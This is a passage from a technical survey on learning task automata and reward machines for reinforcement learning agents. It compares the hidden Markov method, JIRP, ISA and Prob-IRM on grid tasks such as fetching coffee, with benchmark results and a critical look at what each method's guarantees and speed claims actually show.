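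A person who knows the intended task can settle this by answering one membership query: "Does coffee, couch, TV, stairs complete the task if the agent never touches a carpet?" L* could use her answer but couldn't get one from the environment, because the agent can't carry out the sequence. If each of the four errands lay behind its own carpet, and each carpet might or might not matter, 16 tasks would fit all the episodes, and four yes-or-no answers would identify the right one.

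Human review may also help, but an extra requirement is easier to spot than a missing one. If the learner returns B when the task is A, the reviewer can see the carpet in the diagram and question it. If it returns A when the task is B, she has to notice that a requirement is missing.

A second environment can replace the person's answer if it differs from the first in the right place. With one carpet tile removed, the agent can do its errands and reach the stairs over the bare floor. A reward at that point rules out B, and no reward rules out A. Abate and colleagues describe such a change in a three-by-three grid. After somebody removes the carpets, the agent relearns only the parts of its model for the two changed cells and finds that its old automaton still applies. But somebody has to suspect that the carpet matters to choose this change, unless the environments vary so much that it happens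 by chance. The reward in the new environment must also be given for the same task.

### Learning from an expert's behaviour

An expert's behaviour can reveal an automaton even without rewards, because her next move depends on how much of the task she has done. In April 2026, Shehab and colleagues established when such behaviour is enough for their learner, which receives neither rewards nor labels. It is given the environment's transition probabilities, an upper limit on the number of automaton states, and the expert's history policy, which gives the probability of each action in each cell after each path to that cell. The expert maximises reward plus a bonus for varied actions, and the bonus ensures that only one policy is optimal.

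Suppose an expert standing beside the stairs tends to climb them after one path but tends to walk away after another. The two paths must have led to different machine states, since nothing else about her situation differs. Each such pair of paths is a constraint, and a SAT solver looks for labels and transitions that satisfy all the constraints. If she acted the same way after both paths, they could still have led to different machine states.

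Shehab and colleagues prove that the learner never needs paths longer than |S| · u², where |S| is the number of cells and u is the limit on machine states. In the proof, they run the true machine and a candidate side by side. Any longer path must repeat some combination of cell, true state and candidate state, and removing the resulting loop changes neither machine's final state. So if a candidate wrongly merges two long paths, it also wrongly merges two short ones.

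For the coffee grid with five machine states, the limit is 625 steps. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so nobody could list them all. The limit is very conservative, though, since paths of up to nine steps were enough in both experiments, which used four-by-four grids.

The learner recovers a machine that makes the same behaviour optimal in the same environment. Automata A and B reward exactly the same paths in the carpeted grid, so they also produce the same expert. Even complete knowledge of the expert's behaviour there would not answer the carpet question.

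To avoid listing all the paths, Shehab and colleagues also developed an active version. The learner starts with every path up to a short length and samples the machines that still fit. It then finds pairs of paths, one step longer, that end in the same cell. For each pair, it counts the sampled machines that send both paths to the same state and those that send them to different states. The smaller count is the pair's score, so a pair scores highest when it splits the sample in half. The learner looks up the expert's policy after both paths in each of the 250 highest-scoring pairs. If the expert acts differently after the two paths, the learner rules out every machine that sends both to the same state, which is about half of the candidates when the pair is well chosen. Otherwise, it rules out nothing. The learner then repeats the search with paths one step longer.

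In one experiment, a robot patrols four rooms in a fixed order. Paths of up to six steps left 1,152 candidate machines, 36 of which were the correct machine under different names. Halving the candidates exactly five times would have been enough to reach these 36. With a sample of 200 machines, the active version reached them by a path length of 13 in 96.6% of 30 trials, whereas choosing pairs at random left 378 candidates on average. Using every path of up to nine steps also worked, but produced 414 million constraints and took about two hours, compared with 292,000 constraints and about one hour for the active version.

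A program supplied the expert's exact action probabilities in these experiments. The seven rounds from length 7 to length 13 involve up to 1,750 pairs of paths. A human expert would have to act repeatedly after each path before the learner could estimate her probabilities. Shehab and colleagues leave open how well the method works when such estimates contain errors.

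## Simulation experiments: learning the automaton with a hidden Markov model

Abate and colleagues' method learns a task automaton from the agent's own episodes, without an oracle. The agent moves at random and records its position and reward at every step. The method uses these records to estimate how position and task progress change together, extracts an automaton from the estimate, and then removes labels that seem unnecessary for the task. A first version appeared in 2022, and Abate and colleagues published the method at a European AI conference in 2023.

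### Step 1: fitting the hidden states

A hidden Markov model describes a process that moves at random between hidden states, each of which produces a visible observation. The product MDP becomes such a model once the agent follows a fixed random policy. The hidden state is the pair (s, u) of cell and automaton state, and the agent observes only the cell and whether it received a reward. The coffee task on the five-by-five grid has 125 hidden states, so the method must estimate 125 × 125 = 15,625 transition probabilities.

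It begins with the environment alone and estimates a matrix P̂, which contains the probability that the random agent moves from any given cell to any other. Since the agent sees its position, this amounts to counting moves. The method then makes one copy of P̂ for each automaton state and places the copies along the diagonal of a larger matrix. For the shorter task of fetching coffee (u0 to u1) and then climbing the stairs (u1 to u2), the first estimate looks like this:

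| From | To u0 | To u1 | To u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | P̂ | 0 | 0 |
| u1 | 0 | P̂ | 0 |
| u2 | 0 | 0 | P̂ |

Each entry is itself a matrix, nine by nine for a three-by-three grid. In this first estimate, the agent moves around the grid correctly but never makes progress on its task. The method therefore replaces every zero with a small probability ε and rescales each row to sum to 1. The agent can now jump from one copy of the grid to another, but the jump isn't yet more likely at any particular place.

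The Baum-Welch algorithm, a standard way to fit hidden Markov models, then adjusts the matrix to make the recorded episodes more probable. In each pass, it first works out how likely every hidden move was at every step. The weight of a move from hidden state i to hidden state j between steps t and t + 1 is proportional to

α_i(t) · P_ij · E_j(t + 1) · β_j(t + 1)

Here α_i(t) is the joint probability of the observations up to step t and the agent being in state i at that step. P_ij is the current estimate of the probability of moving from i to j, and E_j(t + 1) is the probability that state j produces the observation made at step t + 1, which is always 0 or 1 in this application. β_j(t + 1) is the probability of all later observations if the agent is in j at step t + 1. The algorithm then sets the new P_ij to the expected number of moves from i to j divided by the expected number of departures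 from i. It stops when a full pass changes no row of the matrix by more than 10⁻⁶ in total. The method needs ε because a move with probability zero has zero weight in every pass, so the algorithm could never discover it.

The rewards show where the jumps belong. Every episode starts in the copy for u0 and only the copy for u2 produces a reward, so the agent must have jumped at some point in each successful episode. Suppose it steps onto the stairs 20 times, ten times after fetching coffee and ten times without it. A model that ignores the coffee can do no better than predict a reward half the time, which gives these 20 outcomes a probability of (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. A model that jumps to u1 at the coffee and from there to u2 at the stairs gives them a probability of 1. If the algorithm finds this model, the blocks contain the following moves:

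| From | To u0 | To u1 | To u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | All moves except onto coffee | Moves onto coffee | None |
| u1 | None | All moves except onto stairs | Moves onto stairs |
| u2 | None | None | All moves |

Baum-Welch can fail by settling on a model that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. Abate and colleagues argue that with enough data the method finds the right set of possible transitions if the algorithm reaches the best model overall. The starting values also matter. In the five-state coffee task, the copies for u1, u2 and u3 start out identical if ε is the same everywhere, and Baum-Welch updates identical copies identically. The copies therefore need some small initial difference, such as random variation in ε, before the program can assign them different errands.

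Someone also has to choose the number of copies. Extra copies only produce duplicates and take more time, but with too few, the model can't represent the right automaton. Abate and colleagues derive the number from the fewest distinct labels that were enough to succeed in the recorded episodes. This works when every errand has its own label. But if the guest wants coffee twice, the agent must visit coffee, couch, coffee and couch, which involves only two labels but requires five automaton states.

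### Step 2: Cone Lumping

Step 1 learns which moves between cells advance the task, but it doesn't use the labels. So if there are two coffee cells, it has to learn separately that each leads from u0 to u1. Step 2 takes the graph of all possible moves between pairs (s, u) and marks each edge with the label of the cell where it ends. The method therefore needs the labelling function as an input.

The labelled graph is a non-deterministic finite automaton, in which several edges with the same label can leave one state. For example, an agent in the middle of the grid may have three bare cells around it, so three edges with the empty label lead to three different pairs. The standard way to convert this graph into a DFA is the subset construction, which creates a state for each set of pairs that the agent might be in after a given trace. With 125 pairs, the DFA could have up to 2¹²⁵ states, about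 4 × 10³⁷.

Cone Lumping avoids this by relying on the task automaton being deterministic, which means that a given label can lead from automaton state u to only one next state. All successors of (s, u) with the same label must therefore share an automaton state, so the method merges them. In the example, the three bare neighbours become one state. The method repeats this for every state until there is nothing more to merge. Each round removes at least one state and checks at most every pair of remaining states, so in the worst case the work grows with the cube of the number of states. For 125 states, that is at most about 660,000 checks. On the largest problem, Cone Lumping took 0.43 seconds.

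The merging rule is safe only if the learnt graph is correct. Suppose Step 1 wrongly leaves a small probability of moving from u0 to u1 on a bare cell. Then some pair in u0 has two successors with the empty label, one in u0 and one in u1, and Cone Lumping merges them. The resulting automaton no longer distinguishes an agent with coffee from one without.

Lawson (2023), in *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, an Oxford master's project that extends the method to teams of agents, reports that such false probabilities remain scattered through the matrix even after Baum-Welch has converged. Both the original method and Lawson's therefore ignore every probability below a threshold. A threshold that is too low leaves false edges in the graph, while one that is too high deletes real but rare transitions. In one of Lawson's tasks, two agents have to meet on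 the centre cell of a three-by-three grid. If each is equally likely to be in any cell, they are both in the centre at only one step in 81. Lawson warns that with more agents or larger grids, there may be no threshold that separates the rare transitions from the errors.

### Step 3: removing needless labels

The automaton from Step 2 can contain features of the building that have nothing to do with the task. If every route to the stairs crosses a carpet, the learnt graph has no edge from a bare cell to the stairs, so the automaton requires the agent to visit a carpet first. No episode can show whether this requirement is part of the task, for the reason given in the previous section. Step 3 settles the question by selecting the automaton that needs the fewest labels.

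The method checks whether each label can be removed, one at a time. It merges any two automaton states connected by an edge with that label, so that the label no longer changes the state. Then it runs all the recorded traces through the simplified automaton. If the automaton still accepts every successful trace and rejects every failed one, the method removes the label.

For the carpet, this merges "TV on" with "TV on and carpet crossed", and the automaton still classifies every recorded trace correctly. For the TV, it merges u2 with u3, and the simplified automaton accepts the sequence coffee, couch, stairs. But the agent earned no reward in an episode with exactly that sequence, so the method keeps the TV. This step therefore depends on the failed episodes, because if none of them skips only the TV, the method removes a required part of the task.

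The test took 0.8 milliseconds, but it can remove a label only from the whole automaton. Lawson gives an example in which the agent must fetch coffee and then step on a carpet, and can reach the coffee only by crossing another carpet. The method learns "carpet, coffee, carpet", and the test can't remove the first carpet without also removing the second. Abate and colleagues suggest a further check for labels that completely surround another one.

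### Nine test problems

Abate and colleagues combined three grids with three tasks: coffee and stairs (three automaton states); coffee, couch and stairs (four); and the full coffee task (five). They ran each combination three times and report negligible differences between runs. The agent chose its actions uniformly at random throughout. The table gives the data and the mean time for Step 1, which accounts for almost all the computing time. It also gives the results of an older algorithm by Biermann and Feldman on the smallest grid.

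| Grid | Automaton states | Episodes | Steps per episode | Step 1 | Biermann and Feldman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 275 | 34 | 26 s | 64 s |
| 3 × 3 | 4 | 275 | 34 | 382 s | 18,188 s |
| 3 × 3 | 5 | 500 | 70 | 5,233 s | Over 150,000 s (stopped) |
| 4 × 4 | 3 | 500 | 80 | 661 s | – |
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1,000 | 90 | 3,825 s | – |
| 4 × 4 | 5 | 1,000 | 80 | 38,025 s | – |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 2,000 | 85 | 2,626 s | – |
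| 5 × 5 | 4 | 2,000 | 100 | 16,820 s | – |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 2,000 | 140 | 68,978 s | – |

The largest problem took 280,000 steps of exploration and 19 hours of computing. Computing time rises steeply with the number of automaton states. On the smallest grid, it increased more than 14-fold from three states to four, although the amount of data was the same and the matrix had only 1.8 times as many entries. Most of the increase probably came from extra passes, because Baum-Welch takes longer to converge when there are more ways to divide an episode into stages.

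A second experiment tested whether learning the environment first is worthwhile. For the three-state task, Abate and colleagues compared their method with one version that starts from uniform probabilities and another that knows the environment from the start. Their method was faster than the uniform version, and on larger grids its running time approached that of the version that knows the environment. They conclude that almost all the difficulty lies in learning the automaton. But all three versions use Baum-Welch, so the experiment shows only that learning the environment adds little to the running time of this method. A different algorithm might learn the same automaton much faster.

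### The case for its speed

On the smallest grid, the hidden Markov method learnt the three-state automaton 2.4 times as fast as Biermann and Feldman's 1972 algorithm, and the four-state automaton 48 times as fast. Abate and colleagues ran the 1972 algorithm in a version that uses a SAT solver. This version was the only one of six existing implementations that learnt even the three-state automaton on that grid. Of the others, two returned a wrong automaton, one ran out of time and two stopped with an error.

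One of the two programs that stopped with an error was FlexFringe, a library for learning automata by merging states. Such an error reveals little about the underlying algorithm. *FlexFringe* (2022), the paper on the library, describes merging as a well-known and effective heuristic for this problem. The newer exact solver by Dell'Erba and colleagues needs only a fraction of a second for five states, although it was tested on random problems and not on the long traces of a wandering agent. The evidence from 2022 therefore supports only the claim that the method beat one old algorithm on three small problems.

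Abate and colleagues also claim that their method needs far fewer episodes than related work. Their own comparison doesn't test this, because both algorithms received the same episodes. The older algorithm also found the correct three-state and four-state automata, though more slowly, so those episodes were enough without a hidden Markov model. Episode counts from other papers are hard to compare with these, since many of those agents learn a policy at the same time as the automaton. Abate and colleagues learn only the automaton and don't measure how quickly an agent then learns to carry out the task.

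They left out L*, arguing that a comparison would be unfair because L* needs an oracle and cannot take recorded episodes as input. That is a reasonable objection to comparing computing time, but they could still have compared the number of episodes, because Xu and colleagues had already built a system in which the agent answers membership queries by acting in its environment.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues independently tested the hidden Markov method against their own state-merging algorithm on three grids. They designed the tasks to suit the older method, which can handle only a reward at the end.

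| Grid and task phases | Traces | Average steps per trace | Hidden Markov method | State merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, three phases | 275 | 26.7 | 104.0 s | 1.3 s |
| 4 × 4, four phases | 500 | 124.4 | Over 6,000 s | 3.9 s |
| 5 × 5, five phases | 6,000 | 257.6 | Timed out | 56.1 s |

The first two running times for the hidden Markov method are within about a factor of four of those originally reported for similar problems, so Wu and colleagues probably ran it properly. The time-out is less informative, because the largest dataset contained more than five times as many steps as Abate and colleagues had used. Still, another method was 80 times as fast on the smallest problem and over 1,500 times as fast on the next, which largely undermines the original claim to efficiency.

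Wu and colleagues' algorithm works only in environments where an action always has the same effect, whereas a hidden Markov model can represent slippery floors and unreliable motors. Their algorithm is also given a list of labels that never change the automaton state, such as that of a bare cell. On a 25-by-25 grid with 1,000 traces, the program took seven minutes with this information and had not finished after 48 hours without it. Baum-Welch has to learn from the episodes that bare cells don't change the automaton state, which may account for part of its longer running times.

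### Reaching the goal by chance

The hidden Markov method needs at least one successful episode to learn from, because otherwise an automaton that rejects everything fits every trace. Abate and colleagues chose the episode length so that the random agent completed its task in 20% to 50% of episodes, or between 400 and 1,000 episodes in the largest experiment.

Longer episodes can maintain this rate as the grid grows, but the time a random walker needs to find a given cell grows somewhat faster than the number of cells. A 20-by-20 grid has 16 times as many cells as the largest one tested, so episodes would have to be more than 2,200 steps long. Longer episodes don't help if a mistake ends the episode. If the agent has a one-in-five chance of completing each errand before it breaks a decoration, it completes all four in one episode out of 625, and 2,000 episodes yield about three successes.

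Abate et al. and Lawson both propose, but did not test, active learning as a remedy, in which the agent steers its exploration towards traces that seem informative. Lawson would adjust the exploration based on which traces led to rewards, so the agent must already have found some traces that did.

### Dividing the task among several agents

Lawson's extension shows that a little human knowledge can make learning much simpler when two agents, Red and Blue, share a grid. In one task, Red has to fetch coffee and Blue has to fetch toast, in either order, before they meet at the couch. Treating them as one agent squares the number of positions, and the automaton has to allow for every order in which they might finish their errands. Lawson instead gives each agent a list of the labels relevant to it and runs the hidden Markov method separately for each. Writing these lists requires someone to know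 in advance that Red can ignore the toast and Blue can ignore the coffee.

With these lists, both agents learnt correct automata for two tasks on all three grids, in about seven minutes on the smallest grid and almost five hours on the largest. The version that treats them as one agent didn't converge within three hours on any grid. The comparison is uninformative on the largest grid, where learning separate automata also took more than three hours. In further tests with three, four and five agents, a single automaton for the whole team would have needed 17, 33 and 65 states. The separate automata needed four states each, and the slowest agent took between 14 and 35 minutes.

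A second kind of help, rewarding each agent as soon as it finished its own part of the task, had an even clearer effect. In the two-agent tests, both agents at first received their reward only when the whole task was complete, so an agent that finished early needed an extra automaton state for waiting. When Lawson rewarded them separately, the time for one task fell from 432 to 46 seconds on the smallest grid and from 17,856 to 3,644 seconds on the largest, although the largest-grid run used more and longer episodes. The reward designer can provide this help without answering any queries, if she knows when each agent's part is done.

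Abate and colleagues also suggested replacing Baum-Welch with spectral learning, which computes a model directly from the frequencies of observed sequences instead of improving it over repeated passes. *LATMOS* (2025), which introduces a neural method for learning task automata from demonstrations, includes spectral learning as a baseline. All the methods reached high accuracy on its basic dataset, but spectral learning depended on the chosen model size, which is hard to set when the true automaton is unknown. The test also does not address exploration, because its sequences came from random walks on the automata themselves rather than from an agent exploring an environment.

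### Checking the result

In the experiments, Abate and colleagues knew the true automaton and could compare the learnt one with it. A user without the true automaton would have to rely on the recorded episodes and her own judgement, and the experiments didn't test this.

The method can also omit a requirement, an error that a reviewer easily overlooks. A false edge that survives the threshold can merge "no coffee yet" with "coffee in hand", so the automaton no longer requires coffee. Step 3 can drop the TV if no failed episode shows that it matters. Running the recorded episodes through the finished automaton would expose the missing coffee if the agent ever did the other errands without it and earned no reward. This check cannot expose the missing TV, because no recorded episode contradicted Step 3's removal of that label.

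## Simulation experiments: learning the smallest automaton that fits the episodes

Abate and colleagues' agent finishes exploring before it learns anything about its task. Other methods alternate between exploring and learning the task. The agent starts with a guess at the automaton, trains on it, and keeps every episode whose rewards contradict the guess. A solver then looks for the smallest automaton that fits all the episodes kept so far, and the agent trains on that one. Since the agent explores with a partly trained policy, it can reach situations that random exploration rarely reaches. But the automaton has to fit every episode kept, so a single wrong record can spoil the result.

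### The loop in JIRP

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) presents JIRP, a version of this loop that learns a reward machine. For the task of fetching coffee (c) and then climbing the stairs (s), two states, "no coffee yet" and "coffee in hand", are enough if the episode ends with the reward. Only climbing the stairs in the second state earns a reward of 1. A run of the loop might go as follows, with the bare cells left out.

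| Hypothesis | Next contradicting episode | Predicted rewards | Actual rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, nothing earns a reward | c, s | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| One state, stairs always earn a reward | s, s | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Two states, a second coffee cancels the first | c, c, s | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Two states, coffee and then stairs | None | – | – |

After the first success, the hypothesis "stairs always earn a reward" fits every episode collected so far. An agent that trains on it goes to the stairs, earns nothing, and so produces the episode that refutes it. The third hypothesis takes longer to refute. It is the same size as the correct machine and fits the first two episodes equally well, so the solver may return either. The error appears only when the agent passes the coffee twice.

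To find the smallest machine, JIRP writes a logical formula for one state, then for two, and so on, and gives each to a SAT solver. The formula for k states has a solution exactly when some machine with k states fits the collection, and the solution describes that machine. Such a formula can use these yes-or-no variables:

- for each label and pair of states, whether the label leads from the first state to the second;
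- for each state, label and reward value, whether the machine outputs that reward;
- for each state and each beginning of a recorded trace, whether the machine is in that state at that point.

The constraints give every state exactly one next state and one reward for each label. They also start the machine in its initial state, make it follow its transitions, and make its output match the recorded rewards. With only one state, the reward for the stairs would have to be 1 to fit the episode c, s and 0 to fit the episode s, s. The formula therefore has no solution, so JIRP tries two states.

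A designer can add constraints she knows to be true. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), which uses a similar encoding, offers a "non-stuttering" condition, under which a label that has just moved the machine into a state cannot move it out again. In the example, this condition would have ruled out the third hypothesis immediately, but it would also rule out the correct machine if the guest wanted two coffees in a row.

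### What JIRP keeps and what it guarantees

JIRP trains with counterfactual experiences, updating the Q-values for every state of its hypothesis machine after each step. It observes a reward only for the machine state it is in, so for the others it uses the rewards that the hypothesis predicts. A wrong hypothesis therefore puts wrong values into the other states' Q-tables, and the basic version of JIRP discards all the Q-tables whenever the hypothesis changes.

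An improved version keeps some of the Q-tables. It compares each state of the new machine with each state of the old one, and copies the table if the two machines, started from those states, would give the same rewards for every possible sequence of labels. Xu and colleagues prove that the optimal Q-values of two such states are equal. Suppose the old machine for the full coffee task requires only the couch, the TV and the stairs, and a new episode shows that coffee must come first. The states in which the next errand is the couch, the TV or the stairs are unchanged, so the agent keeps what it has learnt about them and learns only the coffee step from scratch. If the old machine had the first three errands right but lacked the stairs, the correction would change the rewards that follow from every unfinished state, and the agent could reuse nothing.

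JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if the solver always returns a smallest machine and the episodes are long enough. Because the agent occasionally chooses a random action, it eventually produces every trace that fits into an episode. Each episode that contradicts the current hypothesis rules it out permanently. No hypothesis has more states than the true machine, because the true machine also fits the collected episodes. There are only finitely many machines up to that size, so the hypothesis eventually stops changing. If this final hypothesis predicted a wrong reward for some possible trace, it would also do so for a trace short enough to fit into an episode, and the agent would eventually produce that trace and rule the hypothesis out.

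The required episode length is

2^(|M| + 1) · (|A| + 1) − 1

steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of machine states. For 25 cells and a machine with five states, this is about 403 million steps per episode. The figure is a worst case, since it allows for an environment whose possible label sequences are extremely complicated. Xu and colleagues' own episodes lasted between 100 and 1,000 steps, so the theorem gives no assurance about their experiments.

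The experiments also fall outside the theorem because the learned machine may not be the smallest that fits the episodes. Finding the smallest machine is NP-hard, as Gold's result implies, and Xu and colleagues found that SAT solvers did not scale to large problems. They replaced the solver with a fast state-merging heuristic, which always returns a machine that fits the episodes.

They tested this version in three simulated domains. In the first, a car must reach its destination, stopping for exactly one time step at each intersection on ordinary roads and not stopping on priority roads. The other two are a 9-by-12 office grid and a 21-by-21 grid modelled on Minecraft, each with four tasks.

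| Domain | Steps per episode | JIRP's policy optimal within | Minimum number of episodes | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 100 | 100,000 steps | 1,000 | Near zero for up to 2 million steps |
| Office | 1,000 | 150,000 steps | 150 | 60% of the optimum within 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft | 400 | 400,000 steps | 1,000 | 50% of the optimum within 600,000 steps |

These steps cover learning both the machine and the policy. Both baselines were weak. One was Q-learning with a flag for each label that has occurred, and the other was a hierarchical method that learns one sub-policy per label. A flag for "has stopped at an intersection" stays on after the first stop, so it can't help the car at the second intersection. The results show that such tasks need a memory for order and repetition. Xu and colleagues didn't include an agent that knows the true machine, so we can't tell from these results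 how close JIRP comes to one.

In one typical run with the car, the final machine differed from the true one, but both gave the same rewards on every trace that the road network allows. The car would drive correctly, while a person reviewing the diagram would find traffic rules that nobody had written. As in the carpet problem, the theorem permits this difference because it covers only traces that the environment can produce.

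JIRP needs no human answers during learning, but a person must supply the labelling function and a reward signal that is never wrong. In the car example, the labelling function already includes detectors for stops and priority roads.

### Predicting what comes next

When an agent sees only part of its environment, the smallest machine that fits the rewards may be useless. Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with three rooms along a hallway. Pressing a button in the yellow room makes a cookie appear at random in the red or the blue room, and the agent earns 1 for eating it. The agent sees only the room it is in. Because one of its labels is "has just eaten a cookie", a machine with a single state that gives a reward for this label fits every episode. But the agent also needs to remember whether it has pressed the button and which room it has already found empty, and a single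 state can't store this.

Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore look for the machine that best predicts the next label. For each step in the recorded traces, they take the machine state u and the current label l and count the different labels that have ever followed this combination. They write N(u, l) for the set of these labels and search for the machine that minimises the sum of

log |N(u, l)|

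over all steps. From the hallway, a one-state machine may have seen six labels come next: the hallway again, the yellow room, and the red and blue rooms with and without a cookie. Each such step adds log 6, or about 1.79. If a machine state means "the cookie is in the blue room", only four labels can follow, and the step adds 1.39. The best machine for this task has four states: no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the red room, and a cookie in the blue room.

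A machine that captures all the relevant history minimises this sum, given unlimited traces from a policy that tries every action. Toro Icarte and colleagues tried several exact and approximate methods for finding such a machine, and Tabu search found the best ones in a short time. It starts with a random machine and repeatedly moves to the best machine that differs in one transition, without returning to any it has already used. It may still miss the best machine overall. The agent first acts at random to collect traces, then searches for a machine and trains with it. It searches again when a new trace doesn't fit the machine. In three domains of this kind, the method clearly outperformed deep reinforcement learning methods that use recurrent neural networks as memory.

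Partial observability also makes it less reliable to update every machine state after each step. An agent that finds a cookie in the red room would also update the state "the cookie is in the blue room", and this would distort that state's values because the agent could never have found a cookie in the red room while in that state.

The user has to provide the feature detectors and a maximum number of states. The four states of the learned automaton record where the cookie might be, which is a fact about the building. Only the reward for eating the cookie is part of the task. Anyone reviewing the automaton as a task specification has to separate the two, whereas Wu and colleagues' 2025 method learns them as two automata.

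### Subgoal automata

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2021) returned to the aim of explaining how episodes end, but replaced the SAT formula with inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. Their method, ISA, sorts traces into those that reach the goal, those that end in failure and those that are incomplete. The learnt automaton must finish in an accepting state for the first group, a rejecting state for the second and neither for the third. ISA increases the number of states until some automaton handles every example correctly, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues proved that it reaches a correct automaton after finitely many revisions.

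The rules make the automaton more compact than a transition table. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, published in October 2026 by a group that includes Furelos-Blanco, uses an office with eight features, which can form 256 labels. A table needs an entry for each label in every state. A single rule such as "coffee, and neither office nor decoration" covers 32 labels, including combinations the agent has never seen, and a person can read it.

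ISA and the method by Toro Icarte and colleagues also shorten their traces by removing empty labels and immediate repetitions. This makes learning easier but removes information about how long something lasts. A car that stops at an intersection for one step would produce the same shortened trace as a car that stops for two, so neither method could learn a traffic rule that depends on the difference.

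In the 2026 tests without noise, ISA did well on three office tasks, the longest of which required visiting four places in order. It failed on a task that required touching four coloured balls in order, although Furelos-Blanco and colleagues had reported better results in 2021. The 2026 paper attributes the failure to its own training system, which collected episodes in large batches and gave ISA all the contradicting ones at once. This made the learning problem so large that ISA ran out of time. The user must supply ISA with the feature detectors and a signal that distinguishes a failed episode from an unfinished one.

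### One false signal

JIRP and ISA treat every recorded label and reward as exact. Suppose JIRP has found the correct two-state machine for coffee and stairs. In the next episode, the agent steps on the stairs, crosses an empty cell where the coffee detector fires by mistake, and returns to the stairs. The trace is s, c, s with no reward, but the machine predicts a reward at the end.

The smallest machine that fits the enlarged collection has three states. In this machine, if the agent touches the stairs before the coffee, the next coffee does not count. A reviewer might well believe this rule, since real tasks contain similar ones. Later, the agent actually visits the stairs, the coffee and the stairs again, and earns its reward. The collection now contains the same sequence of labels with two different outcomes. No reward machine of any size can fit both, so a program that keeps adding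 states until it finds a fit never finishes.

Even good detectors produce many false signals when the thing they detect is rare. In an example from the 2026 paper, 2 of the 108 cells in an office contain coffee, and the detector gives the right answer 99% of the time in both kinds of cell. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent is at a coffee cell when the detector fires is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

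About one coffee signal in three is therefore false.

Noise in the rewards causes the same contradiction. If the agent earns 0.9 for coffee and stairs in one episode and 1.1 in another, no machine with fixed rewards fits both. Corazza and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with stochastic reward machines, in which a transition outputs a random reward instead of a fixed number. A transition whose rewards vary by up to 0.2 around 1 can explain both episodes with no extra state. The learner needs a limit on this variation, since a single state with unlimited noise could explain any rewards. Stochastic reward machines don't solve the problem of the false coffee signal, where the recorded labels are wrong.

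### Fitting most of the episodes

Prob-IRM, the method in the 2026 paper, handles false labels by letting the learner leave some examples unexplained. It extends ISA in four steps.

1. The agent converts each detector signal into a probability, such as 0.65 for coffee, and stores these probabilities instead of definite labels.
2. From each stored trace, the program draws ten versions with definite labels. In the example, six or seven of the ten would contain the false coffee, and the rest would read s, s.
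3. The program looks for the machine with the lowest total of two costs: the length of its rules and a penalty for each example that it gets wrong. Examples that turn up more often carry a higher penalty.
4. The agent trains with a probability for each machine state instead of a single current state. It learns a new machine when the old one predicts too poorly how episodes end.

An extra rule about the stairs now adds a penalty, and if only one episode supports the rule, ignoring that episode usually adds a smaller one. The learner can also drop a real rule this way if the rule seldom matters, so Prob-IRM gives more weight to rare kinds of outcome and adds examples generated from its previous machine. Those examples also preserve any mistakes in that machine, but they have a quarter of the weight of observed ones.

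The team tested Prob-IRM on three tasks in randomly generated offices and three in a continuous world of moving balls. In the main tests, only the detector for the first required feature was noisy (both detectors were for the task with coffee and mail in either order). When a noisy detector fired, it was right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, depending on the test. Prob-IRM performed about as well as an agent with a correct handwritten machine on almost all the tasks, though it took longer to learn in the offices. The exception was the task of visiting four places with the detector at 80%, where one difficult set of maps pulled down the average. ISA did much worse under noise on the tasks it could otherwise solve. A recurrent network without any automaton never solved the office tasks reliably, even with perfect detectors.

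The noise was milder than "80%" suggests, because that figure is the share of coffee signals that were correct. With coffee in only 2 of the 108 cells, such a detector is correct in about 99.5% of all steps. A detector that was wrong in 20% of all steps would give about 13 false coffee signals for every true one.

With detectors that were right 80% of the time, agents learnt to visit up to three places in order. Performance began to fall at four places and dropped sharply at five, because the chance of recording a successful episode without any error shrinks exponentially with the number of places. Detector errors also increased the share of training time spent learning the automaton. In the four-place task, this share averaged 0.2% with perfect detectors and 27% with detectors that were right 80% of the time, with a maximum of 75%.

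An agent can perform well with an incorrect machine. In the coffee task, when every relevant detector was noisy, agents with a learnt machine did better than agents with the correct one. An agent with the correct machine gradually comes to believe that it has finished, because small probabilities of false coffee and office signals add up over a long episode. The learnt machine slows this build-up, so it suits an agent with unreliable detectors, but a reviewer would find that it differs from the intended task.

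Repeated signals can mislead the agent in a similar way. If it stands still while the coffee detector keeps firing, Prob-IRM treats each signal as new evidence. In the paper's example, the probability that the agent has coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then 96% over two more steps, although the agent has learnt nothing new. The team found that this had little practical effect in its experiments.

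Prob-IRM also lacks ISA's guarantee that the revisions will end. If visiting either of two places completes the task and an extra rule is penalized more than ignoring one of them, the learner can switch forever between a machine that accepts only the first place and one that accepts only the second. The team considers this unlikely in practice, because each switch needs more new episodes than the last, and the hundredth needs about 500 million.

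The person's role in this method is to judge outcomes. Prob-IRM allows labels to be uncertain but assumes that the agent always knows whether an episode has ended in success or failure. The paper justifies this assumption by suggesting that a supervisor, such as a human, could assess completion accurately. In the experiments, a simulator made these judgments. A human supervisor would have had to judge more than 65 episodes per training round without a mistake, since each round used 32,768 steps and most office episodes could last at most 500.

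### Learning the labels as well

Someone still has to build the detectors or provide the data to train them. In one test, the Prob-IRM team trained simple classifiers on correctly labelled observations from 1,000 random episodes. Their average scores, which account for both missed and false detections and have a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. Agents using these classifiers fell short of the best possible performance even when given the correct machine, and did only slightly worse when they had to learn it. Most of the loss in this test therefore came from the detectors.

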